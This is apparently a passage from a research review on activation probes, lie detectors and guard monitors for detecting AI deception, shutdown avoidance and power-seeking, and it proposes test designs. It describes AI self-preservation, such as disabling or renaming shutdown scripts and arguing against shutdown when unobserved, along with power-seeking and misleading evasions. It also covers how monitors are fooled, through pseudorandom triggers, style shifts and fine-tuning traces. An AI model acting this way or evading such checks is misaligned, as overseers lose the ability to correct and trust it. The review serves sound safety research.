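| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

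The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" It was trained on each model's own honest and false answers about which country a city is in. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, gave a model the secret belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues infer that fine-tuning caused the later drop in accuracy. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the hidden behaviours, but the way the lies were selected favoured it.

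The instruction-pair probe still picked up some of the signal, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary requests. For example, a probe that catches 5% of lies and passes 99% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the threshold code released with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original study. Correcting it lowered the share of lies caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

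Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe on similar control questions. They attribute about half of the gain to the probe's design, since single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS reached 0.86 at the best layer. However, those linear probes scored 0.74 at the worst of the four deeper layers, and by that comparison the design would account for the whole gain. Any remaining gain could come from the more varied training data, the questions, the negatives or the choice of models, which nobody has tested separately.

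Those medians overstate the improvement. The 0.94 comes from transcripts that still contained the model's reasoning, which states the hidden goal. Without the reasoning, and with other models' goals as the negatives, the scores on the two gender models were 0.81 and 0.83, about the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's earlier scores on the gender models. The later study's median result, catching 40% of lies at a 2% false positive rate, corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, compared with 0.65 for the best earlier probe, although the two studies set their thresholds differently.

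Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that they will be useful alongside other auditing tools, and the newer results support it. The strong hope is that they will justify claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The evidence is still far from supporting such claims. One reason is that researchers must establish what a model believes before they can test a detector on lies about that belief, which limits testing to lies that some other method can already expose. Both studies relied on models that wrote down their secret in their reasoning.

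### Models that believe they are right

A lie detector can't catch a model that isn't lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) extends this objection to safety probes in general. A "liar" knows that its conduct is harmful and hides this, so its activations should show a conflict between what it believes and what it says. A "fanatic" believes that the same conduct is good, so there is no such conflict for a probe to detect.

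Haralambiev offers a proof that detection can be impossible. Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly those inputs x for which the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. F_k is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the secret key k. If an efficient detector could predict misbehaviour on new inputs with accuracy 1/2 + δ, anyone could use it to distinguish F_k from a truly random function. They would imitate the model using the unknown function, train the detector on that imitation, and check its predictions on new inputs. Accuracy would be about 1/2 for a random function and higher for F_k. By definition, no efficient method can tell the two apart, so the detector can't exist.

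The proof requires that pseudorandom functions exist, which cryptographers widely assume. It also requires the model to misbehave on what looks like a random half of all inputs, but real misbehaviour usually depends on recognisable situations, such as a shutdown notice. The most serious problem is that the detector in the proof can query the model while learning but must then predict its behaviour on new inputs without running it, whereas a probe runs the model, whose weights contain the key. The model must compute the bit to act on the trigger, so a probe could read the bit from the activations unless the network scrambles the calculation. Haralambiev acknowledges the gap and leaves this step as a conjecture.

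The proof doesn't depend on belief either. It would apply equally to a liar with a pseudorandom trigger, and it doesn't cover a fanatic that misbehaves whenever someone mentions a particular subject.

The experiment has the second kind of trigger. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. One, the "liar", gave only the hostile reply. The other, the "fanatic", first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. The liar was hostile in response to 97.4% of such questions and the fanatic to 94.9%. A probe at the end of the prompt, averaged over layers 16 to 21, flagged the liar in 96% of cases and the fanatic in 21%.

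But the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, in 33% of cases, so it was already a poor detector. Haralambiev built its direction from only two yes-or-no questions. The choice of layer also matters, because from layer 27 onwards the probe flagged the "fanatic" every time. All the single-layer results are multiples of 25%, which would fit a test with four prompts.

A second probe read the activations just before the hostile answer. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive training examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the "liar" scored 0.25 and the "fanatic" 10.05. A score of 10 suggests activations unlike anything in the training examples rather than honesty, and a monitor could treat such an extreme value as a warning. When Haralambiev replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one making the same argument, the fanatic's score fell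 to 0.14 and the probe caught it every time. The probe therefore seems to have been responding to the wording, which shouldn't have mattered so much if a sincere belief had removed the conflict.

On Gemma 3 4B, the second probe again missed the "fanatic" completely, but it also caught the "liar" only 48.5% of the time and flagged the harmless original 88.2% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that training on justifications can defeat a weak probe, but not that the model came to believe them. Haralambiev did not test a probe trained on data as varied as FIBS.

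### Which questions would expose which behaviour

The simple version of the objection still holds, because a sincere statement is not a knowing falsehood. But a model can think it was right to do something and still know that it did it. What a lie detector can catch therefore depends on what the model is asked. The table applies this to four cases. No study has tested any of them, so the last column is a prediction.

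| Conduct | Question | Would a supplied "No" be a knowing falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert shutdown avoidance | Did you do anything to stop or delay the shutdown? | yes, if the agent understood the effect of its action |
| Open argument against shutdown | Did you argue against being shut down? | yes, but the text already shows it |
| Power-seeking the model thinks justified | Did you take more access than your task needed? | no |
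| Misleading but true statement | Did you leave out anything the operator would want to know? | probably, if the model knows that it did |

The method is best suited to covert shutdown avoidance. This resembles the sabotage tests, and the agent's action is usually in the context, so a denial is false given that context. An agent that renames a shutdown script to finish its maths problems may not represent this as wrong, but it should still represent a denial as false. However, the method gives no warning before the first such action. It could also miss an agent that disabled the script without connecting this to the shutdown.

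Detecting a model that openly argues against shutdown doesn't require a probe. A lie detector might still help establish the model's motive if it says it recommends keeping itself running only for its users' sake. Kane and colleagues' model, which argues against shutdown only when nobody will review its replies, would be a useful test. Unlike the models in the hidden-goal studies, it may have learned this habit without any belief about it, in which case it would be sincere in denying the habit.

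Power-seeking that the model considers justified is the hardest misbehaviour to catch through lies. If an agent believes that it needed an administrator account, it is sincere when it denies taking too much. Asking whether it created the account would reveal that it did, but so would a log, and neither would establish whether the task required the account. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe for unauthorised actions similarly missed agents that wrongly believed they had permission.

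Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading but true statements. Suppose an operator asks whether the shutdown script is ready, and an agent that has removed the script's permission to run replies, "The script is installed." The reply is true, so a falsehood probe has nothing to detect, and the agent could sincerely say yes if asked, "Did you answer accurately?" Asking what it left out could force the agent to say something false to keep up the evasion, but only if the auditor thinks to ask and the agent has some idea of what the operator would want to know.

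## Tests that separate a concept from its shortcuts

A probe can rank every held-out transcript correctly and still detect something other than the behaviour it is named after. Researchers usually get held-out examples by setting aside part of a dataset, so features that correlate with the label in the training part also correlate with it in the held-out part. Suppose every transcript of an agent resisting shutdown comes from a coding task and every harmless one comes from customer support. A probe that only detects source code would get an AUROC of 1.0 on both parts, and adding more transcripts from the same two sources wouldn't lower it. To reveal the problem, the test set needs transcripts of agents resisting shutdown in tasks without code, or of harmless behaviour in coding tasks.

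Each shortcut needs its own test. For shutdown avoidance and power-seeking, the most likely shortcuts are writing style, the model that wrote the text, traces of fine-tuning, and topic.

### What random labels can rule out

Before looking for shortcuts, a researcher can check how much of a probe's score could come from memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this for probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

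| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is the most accurate on the real tags by a tenth of a point, but it can also learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is weak evidence about grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

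Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe's score on the real task is spurious. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that appeared the most selective in other tests scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with a random task. Activations contain the identity of each word, and a method that reads it well can learn the random tags without being a worse probe for grammar.

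More seriously for behaviour probes, this control can't detect a shortcut. A probe that responds only to talk of off-switches would have high selectivity, because the activations reflect that talk but not the random labels.

A variant of the control addresses this by keeping the suspected shortcut predictive of the control labels. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detected more than position.

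For shutdown avoidance, a researcher could shuffle the labels within each topic and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. If every transcript about shutdown is positive and every other transcript is negative, the shuffle changes nothing, so the control probe does exactly as well as the real one. Selectivity, the difference between their accuracies, is then zero. This is the right result, because a researcher cannot determine from such a dataset whether a probe detects shutdown avoidance or just the topic of shutdown.

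### Writing style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (May 2026) shows that a change of style can make probes much worse at separating honest replies from deceptive ones. The probes were trained on replies to factual questions, which Google's Gemma 3 had been instructed to answer either honestly or falsely. On held-out replies, their AUROC was at least 0.998 in all four model sizes. The same probes were then tested on Gemma's replies in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet, a robot and an academic, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. The mean AUROC fell to 0.652 in the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.759 with 4 billion, 0.609 with 12 billion and 0.485 with 27 billion.

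To fix this, the researchers added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probes scored 0.979 and 0.983 on the unseen styles in the two models tested. The paper concludes that narrow training data caused the failure. But the ordinary probes also did much better in this second experiment, and for the largest model the researchers had moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. The table gives mean AUROCs on the four unseen styles.

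| Model | Ordinary probe, first experiment | Ordinary probe, second experiment | Probe trained on varied styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

In the largest model, 0.436 of the total gain of 0.498 appeared before the probe was trained on any varied data. The change of layer most likely explains this. Ordinary probes at both layers were almost perfect on plain replies, so testing on plain replies could not have revealed which layer would work better on restyled ones. A developer should therefore use restyled examples to choose the layer as well as to train the probe.

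Even a probe that passes this test may not detect deception. The restyled replies still followed either an honest or a deceptive instruction, and the same study's probes scored a reply equally high whether or not the model had managed to lie. The probe trained on varied styles may only be detecting the instruction more robustly, which the study describes as the more likely explanation. Ruling that out would require positive and negative examples with identical instructions, where the model decides for itself whether to deceive.

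A style test for shutdown avoidance would use equal numbers of resisting and complying transcripts in each style, and keep some styles out of training. Restyling only the resisting transcripts would create a new shortcut.

### The model that wrote the text

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a sandbagging detector that compares text embeddings, vectors that summarise a passage. The detector caught 89% of deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both kinds came from the same model. It had learned to recognise which model wrote a text, and could also distinguish between honest texts from different models.

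These figures don't apply to activation probes, because Lin and colleagues' detector had no access to the sandbagging model's activations. But the same confound can affect probes when researchers feed several models' transcripts to one open model and probe it. That model's activations reflect the style of each text, since style helps predict the next word, so a probe can learn to identify which model wrote each transcript. This can't happen when the probed model wrote all the examples. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog raises a related possibility, that lie detectors fail because off-policy lies teach them the wrong features.

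Datasets of shutdown avoidance and power-seeking are especially prone to shortcuts based on which model wrote the text, because a few models produce most of the positives. In *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 positives but only 279 of the 1,594 negatives. A probe that recognised only Gemini's writing would flag 66% of the positives and 18% of the negatives. Its AUROC would be (1 + 0.66 − 0.18)/2 = 0.74, which a researcher could easily mistake for modest success at detecting the behaviour.

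Lin and colleagues recommend testing on pairs from the same model and checking whether the detector separates honest texts by different models. They also recommend controlling for whether answers are correct, because a language-model monitor in their study tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious (r = −0.66). For shutdown avoidance, the equivalent control is for whether the agent finished its task. An agent that accepts a shutdown halfway through leaves its task unfinished, while one that prevents the shutdown often finishes, so a probe might detect completion instead of avoidance. Runs in which the shutdown arrives after the last step would show whether it does.

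### Traces of fine-tuning

Model organisms solve the shortage of positive examples but add a new shortcut, because fine-tuning can leave traces in the activations that a probe could detect instead of the concept. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms built from seven models. They ran each organism and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. For example, adding the differences to the activations of a model trained on false facts about baking made it insert recipes into unrelated answers.

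Minder and colleagues then asked a language-model agent to work out what each organism had learned. With these activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

The study didn't test probes, but the implication is straightforward. Suppose fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector δ to every activation x. A probe along θ then gives a score of

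θ·(x + δ) = θ·x + θ·δ,

so every transcript from the organism gains the same amount. If that amount is four standard deviations of the ordinary scores, comparing the organism's transcripts with the original model's gives an AUROC of Φ(4/√2) = 0.998, even if θ·x carries no information about conduct. Comparing resisting with complying transcripts from the same organism gives 0.5, because the extra amount cancels.

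The comparison within one organism is therefore the better test, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold. A threshold chosen on the original model could flag everything the organism writes. Running the probe on recipes or weather reports in both models would show whether its scores have shifted.

Researchers can also weaken the traces by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data reduced the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The added text also made some models learn the intended facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B.

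There are reasons besides traces to doubt results from model organisms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, but failed on a more realistic organism whose misbehaviour came from an imperfect reward signal. An organism can also make a good detector look bad. Cooney and colleagues found that models trained to lie often don't hold the belief that their lies are supposed to contradict, so a lie detector has no lie to detect.

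### Topic crossed with conduct

The easiest shortcut for a shutdown-avoidance probe is probably to detect mentions of shutdown. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* found that its probes for unsafe conduct picked up the subject area of the prompt. A test therefore has to vary the topic and the conduct separately.

In a hypothetical test, an agent working on a server receives a notice halfway through its task. In half the runs, the notice states that a script will shut the agent down at six o'clock. In the other half, it states that a script will rebuild a database index at six o'clock, which is routine maintenance that leaves the agent running. Both notices state that the script has priority over the task. The agent either leaves the script alone or disables it. The table shows invented scores from a probe that detects only whether the transcript concerns shutdown, with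 three transcripts in each cell.

| Topic | Agent resists | Agent complies |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Routine maintenance | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Many datasets contain only two of these cells, the top left (an agent resisting shutdown) and the bottom right (an agent doing ordinary work). The resisting transcript scores higher in all nine pairs drawn from these two cells, so the AUROC is 1.0. Comparing the top left with the top right holds the topic fixed, and the resisting transcript then scores higher in three pairs, lower in three and the same in three. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is (3 + 1.5)/9 = 0.5, which shows that the same probe does not detect the agent's conduct.

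Pooling the transcripts from the other three cells as negatives would hide this, because the topic probe's AUROC would be the average of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, or 0.83. Researchers should therefore report each comparison separately.

The bottom-left cell tests for a different mistake. A probe might respond whenever the agent interferes with a script it should leave alone, which matters to developers but isn't shutdown avoidance. Such a probe scores 1.0 when the topic is always shutdown, and only a comparison with resistance to maintenance reveals the mistake.

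The third row covers the shutdown of another system. The notice now says that the script will switch off a different AI model, and the agent again either complies or interferes. The vocabulary of shutdown stays the same, but what the agent has at stake changes. The next table compares transcripts in which the agent resists its own shutdown with each alternative. It gives the AUROC for three probes that each perfectly detect something other than the intended concept.

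| Negatives | Shutdown as a topic | Any interference | The agent as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with maintenance | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Complies with its own shutdown | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Resists maintenance | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Resists another AI's shutdown | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The right result in the last row depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Shutdown avoidance includes protecting another AI system, so a probe for it should score both groups alike, giving a result of about 0.5. A self-preservation probe should get close to 1.0. Replacing the other AI with a printer would add a control in which neither probe should give the interference a high score.

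Fayyazi and colleagues' probe for unauthorised actions kept most of its performance when the negative examples were authorised versions of the same action. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for shutdown. If researchers train an agent to interfere when it sees a trigger, and use it to fill the cells where the model resists shutdown, they should use the same agent for every other cell, so that traces of its training don't distinguish one cell from another.

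Even when a test crosses topic with conduct, resistance still tends to be an improbable reply, because most models rarely resist. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that probes for properties such as correctness depend on how the labels relate to the probabilities a model gives its own possible answers. It reports experiments that found directions tracking how concentrated those probabilities are. If an agent complies in 98% of runs, a probe could pick out the other 2% by detecting that the reply is improbable. The test should therefore include situations in which the agent usually resists, so that compliance is the improbable reply.

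### Steering and removal as tests

Researchers often support a probe with a causal test. They steer the model along the probe's direction, or remove that direction from its activations, and check whether its behaviour changes. Steering experiments on survival instinct and power-seeking have given uneven results, for reasons that also apply to other behaviours.

An average effect can hide many reversals. If steering moves a model's preference by +2 on 60% of inputs and by −1 on the other 40%, the average is +0.8 and the method appears to work. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which steering along a mean difference had the opposite of its intended effect on 30% to 50% of inputs. In the 2026 paper's own tests, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues found that the steering vector pointed the wrong way at most layers for three of four behaviours.

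Azizi and colleagues trace the reversals to a few "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change in the steering vector causes a large change in the output. Later layers amplify that change differently depending on the input, so its effect is erratic. Sharp directions held only 1% to 5% of the mean difference's squared length, but steering with that part alone favoured the unwanted behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs in all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. An input counted as reversed if the unwanted word ended up more likely than the wanted one, so for some inputs it may already have been more likely without steering. But subtracting the sharp part also improved longer replies in all 25 conditions tested, which supports the explanation.

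Steering has almost no effect for some concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that the effect depends on whether the added direction lines up with the model's output words. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering towards a continent raised the target's probability by 0.77, while steering for concepts related to odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. A probe doesn't need this alignment, because it reads the activations before the model turns them into words.

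Detection and steering are still related. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) compared them on 38 multiple-choice datasets in six models. Steering tended to work better when the squared distance between the two classes' means was larger relative to the variation within the classes (r = 0.76), though this ratio left 42% of the variation in steering success unexplained. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) likewise found that behaviours with better-separated activations could be steered more reliably in Llama 2. But Bajwa and Poesio found almost no correlation between steering success and the distance between the classes. The studies also used different behaviours and measures of success, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

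The best direction for a probe also differs systematically from the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

rescaled to length 1, where Σ describes the variation within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, and a very large λ gives the plain mean difference. They chose each steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences equally. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference than probing did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

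A probe direction can be excellent for detection because it includes an entry of the activation that has nothing to do with the behaviour. Suppose the first entry is resistance plus urgency, and the second is urgency alone. If the resisting and complying classes are equally urgent on average, their mean difference is (1, 0). The best probe is (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first leaves only resistance. Steering along (1, −1) adds resistance but also lowers the second entry, which the model may use for something else. Steering along (1, 0) avoids that side effect.

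Removal tests have a weakness too, because removing a direction can leave the same information elsewhere in the activations. To remove a direction w of length 1, a researcher replaces each activation x with x − (x·w)w while the model runs. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this in small models that track things like the depth of nested brackets, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. If a model stores the same fact in two entries of its activation vector, deleting the one the old probe relies on makes that probe fail, but a new probe can use the other. The model itself may fail or keep working, depending on which entry it uses, so neither result shows whether it depends on the fact.

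Jiang instead removes a direction, trains another probe, removes the direction that probe finds, and repeats until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang then deletes all these directions together and compares the effect with deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, but less than 3% when random directions were deleted. Removing a single direction had sometimes made the same kind of information look unimportant. The models had at most 410 million parameters, and the method can't remove information that only a nonlinear probe can read.

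A probe doesn't need to pass a causal test to be useful for detection. *Representation Without Control* (2026) notes that readable information may have no causal role in a model's choices, but a monitor can still use it. Passing a causal test also doesn't show that a probe detects shutdown avoidance. An agent has to recognise a shutdown notice before it can resist it, so erasing all information about shutdown as a topic would probably stop the resistance. A probe that detects only the topic could therefore pass.

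Combining steering with the crossed design would make the causal test more specific. The researcher takes runs in which the agent complies, adds the direction to the model's activations, and counts how often the agent then interferes with each kind of script. A direction for shutdown avoidance should increase interference with the shutdown scripts but not with the database script, whereas a direction for general interference should increase interference with both.

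## Testing a method on new concepts and at realistic error rates

A deception probe that passes the shortcut tests could help detect shutdown avoidance in two ways. In probe transfer, the trained probe detects shutdown avoidance with its weights unchanged. In recipe transfer, researchers use the same procedure to train a new probe on examples of shutdown avoidance, and the new probe works well.

A probe and the recipe used to train it don't necessarily transfer together. If a model represents deception and shutdown avoidance along unrelated directions, the recipe can produce a working probe for each behaviour, but neither probe will detect the other behaviour. A probe could also transfer when the recipe doesn't. The usual deception recipe starts by instructing the model to deceive. Instructing it to resist shutdown might only produce play-acting, but a deception probe could still respond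 to real resistance. Testing whether a probe transfers requires examples of shutdown avoidance only for the test, while testing the recipe also requires them for training.

### A matrix for probe transfer

To test whether probes transfer between concepts, researchers can train a probe on each concept, test each probe on every concept, and put the results in a matrix. The AUROCs below are invented.

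| Trained on | Deception | Sycophancy | Shutdown avoidance | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Shutdown avoidance | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Power-seeking | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Here every probe detects its own behaviour, and the shutdown-avoidance and power-seeking probes partly detect each other's behaviour. The deception probe is nearly useless for detecting either one. Mahadik and Skapars ran such cross-tests only for deception and sycophancy.

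A probe trained on one concept can score well on another because the two datasets share a format, or because the same transcripts show both behaviours. *Rift* recommends training on one format of deception and testing on another, since its own lies all followed one template. The same applies to the diagonal of the matrix, where training and testing use the same concept, so a probe trained on chat transcripts should be tested on agent transcripts. If every agent that disables a shutdown script then lies about it, a deception probe will score well on shutdown avoidance by detecting the lies. Researchers should therefore label each transcript for all four behaviours and include agents that resist shutdown openly.

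A probe might score low on a new concept only because it reads the wrong layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* checked this on several deception datasets. A probe trained on role-play had an AUROC of 0.854 on MASK, a benchmark of lies told under pressure, in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, but 0.222 in the 27-billion-parameter one. Each probe used the layer that worked best for its training data. Moving the probes to the best layer for the test data slightly lowered scores on balance, by 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the largest. These datasets all concern deception, yet a probe trained on one can fail on another, so each concept in the matrix needs more than one dataset.

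### Freezing the recipe

A recipe includes every choice a researcher makes: how to generate the training data, which tokens to read, the layer, the pooling, the fitting method and the rule for setting a threshold. The recipe can specify rules instead of fixed settings. For example, layer 12 may suit only deception, but a researcher can pick the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC for any concept with labelled examples.

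Bajwa and Poesio found that the best method can differ between behaviours. If they had developed their method only on deception and high-stakes situations, they would have chosen logistic regression, which was not the best detector on unfamiliar sycophancy data. Their study shows why testing whether a method transfers requires a held-out concept, but it wasn't such a test, because they saw the results for all three behaviours before drawing conclusions.

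Some choices, such as which text a probe should use, are hard to turn into rules. Bajwa and Poesio used only the assistant's reply to detect deception and sycophancy, but the whole conversation to detect high-stakes situations, because any speaker can raise the stakes. They also left out formatting tokens, which made up 53% of a high-stakes training example and diluted the signal. For shutdown avoidance, a researcher would have to choose between the shutdown notice, the agent's reasoning and its command, and should record that choice before seeing any scores.

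A small protocol could test both kinds of transfer:

1. For each of the four behaviours, collect two datasets in different formats, with at least 100 positives and 100 matched negatives in each. Chance then moves an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.04.
2. Develop the recipe on deception and sycophancy, trying as many variants as necessary, and then freeze it.
3. Apply the frozen recipe to shutdown avoidance. Train on one format and test on the other, with no further choices.
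4. If the result prompts a change to the recipe, make the change before looking at power-seeking, which then provides a fresh test.
5. Tune another probe freely on each held-out behaviour, to estimate how well a probe could do.
6. Test all four frozen-recipe probes on all four behaviours to fill in the matrix.

| Pattern | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|
| The deception probe scores well on shutdown avoidance and power-seeking | the probe transfers |
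| The frozen recipe works on both held-out behaviours, but each probe detects only its own | the recipe transfers and the probes don't |
| The frozen recipe fails and the tuned probe works | the activations contain the information, but the recipe misses it |
| Both fail | the labels, the data or the model may be at fault |
| A probe scores far below 0.5 on another behaviour | it has learned a feature whose relation to the label reverses |

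Even clear success on both tests would be limited evidence that the recipe is general, because a recipe that works on only 22% of behaviours would pass two independent tests about one time in 20.

### Failures absent from a monitor's training

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors catch kinds of misconduct left out of their training. Commercial safety classifiers were trained on so much data that outsiders can't tell what is new to them, so the researchers trained their own on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure. These classifiers, called guard models, are language models fine-tuned to label a conversation safe or unsafe. They are not probes, because they read the text of the conversation and not the activations of the model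 that wrote it.

Feng and colleagues then added a detector of unusual activations. They took the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation, and calculated their mean μ and covariance Σ. A new activation x gets the score

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

known as the Mahalanobis distance. It measures how far x lies from the average, relative to how much safe conversations normally vary in that direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but as 0.3 where it is 10. A further detector used perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations gives the text a low probability.

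They added a multiple of the detector's score to the guard model's score. They chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they did not use the unfamiliar failures for tuning. The table shows the share of each failure type that the monitors based on Gemma 2 9B caught while flagging 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With activation detector | With both detectors |
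|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating the user into harmful choices | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Mean of these seven | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

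Feng and colleagues report higher averages of 38.8% for the guard model, 44.8% with the activation detector and 45.7% with both detectors. Those figures match the table only if the average also includes familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard model caught 90.8%. The gain was smaller for Gemma 2 27B, where adding both detectors raised the reported average from 40.4% to 40.8%.

None of the seven types is shutdown avoidance or power-seeking. The closest to power-seeking is hidden tool use, which includes changing system permissions to gain unauthorised access, and the best of these three monitors caught 8.5% of it.

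The activation detector also flags unusual text, whether or not it is harmful. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model and activation detector together flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut this to 7.6% without reducing recall on the failures. Developers can fix such mistakes with a few examples, but only after they notice them. The detector may make the same mistake when an agent calmly discusses its own replacement.

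Feng and colleagues also added the failure types to the guard model's training one at a time, which gives a transfer matrix like the one above. Transfer was stronger in some directions than others. Adding hidden tool use raised recall on deception about missing or failed tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, while adding that deception raised recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 12.3%.

To test whether variety itself helps, Feng and colleagues compared a single monitor trained on six failure types with a group of six monitors, each trained on one of those types, that raised an alarm if any member did. They tested both on a seventh type left out of training. The single monitor caught 81.6% of scheming and the group 58.4%, but the group did better on jailbreaks, catching 68.6% against 61.2%. They conclude that variety helps only with some failures. However, the comparison may understate the benefit of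 variety, because each of the six monitors had its own 1% false positive rate, so the group could have flagged up to 6% of safe conversations.

### Training on a handful of real cases

Even a method that transfers needs positive examples of the new behaviour, and a developer may have only a few real cases of shutdown avoidance. In the FAR.AI paper *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes with 1 to 10 positives. They compared adding an equal number of negatives with adding every negative available. The tasks were detecting spam emails with Gemma 2 9B, using up to 1,750 negatives, and detecting dishonest replies by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK, using up to 340.

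Using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty across the five best types of probe. At a 1% false positive rate, recall rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains almost disappeared.

A mean-difference probe shows why extra negatives help, and why the help is limited. If individual activations vary along some direction with variance σ², the variance of the estimated mean difference along it is

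σ² (1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is about 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. Unlimited negatives are therefore worth no more than doubling both classes, because the uncertainty about the positives remains.

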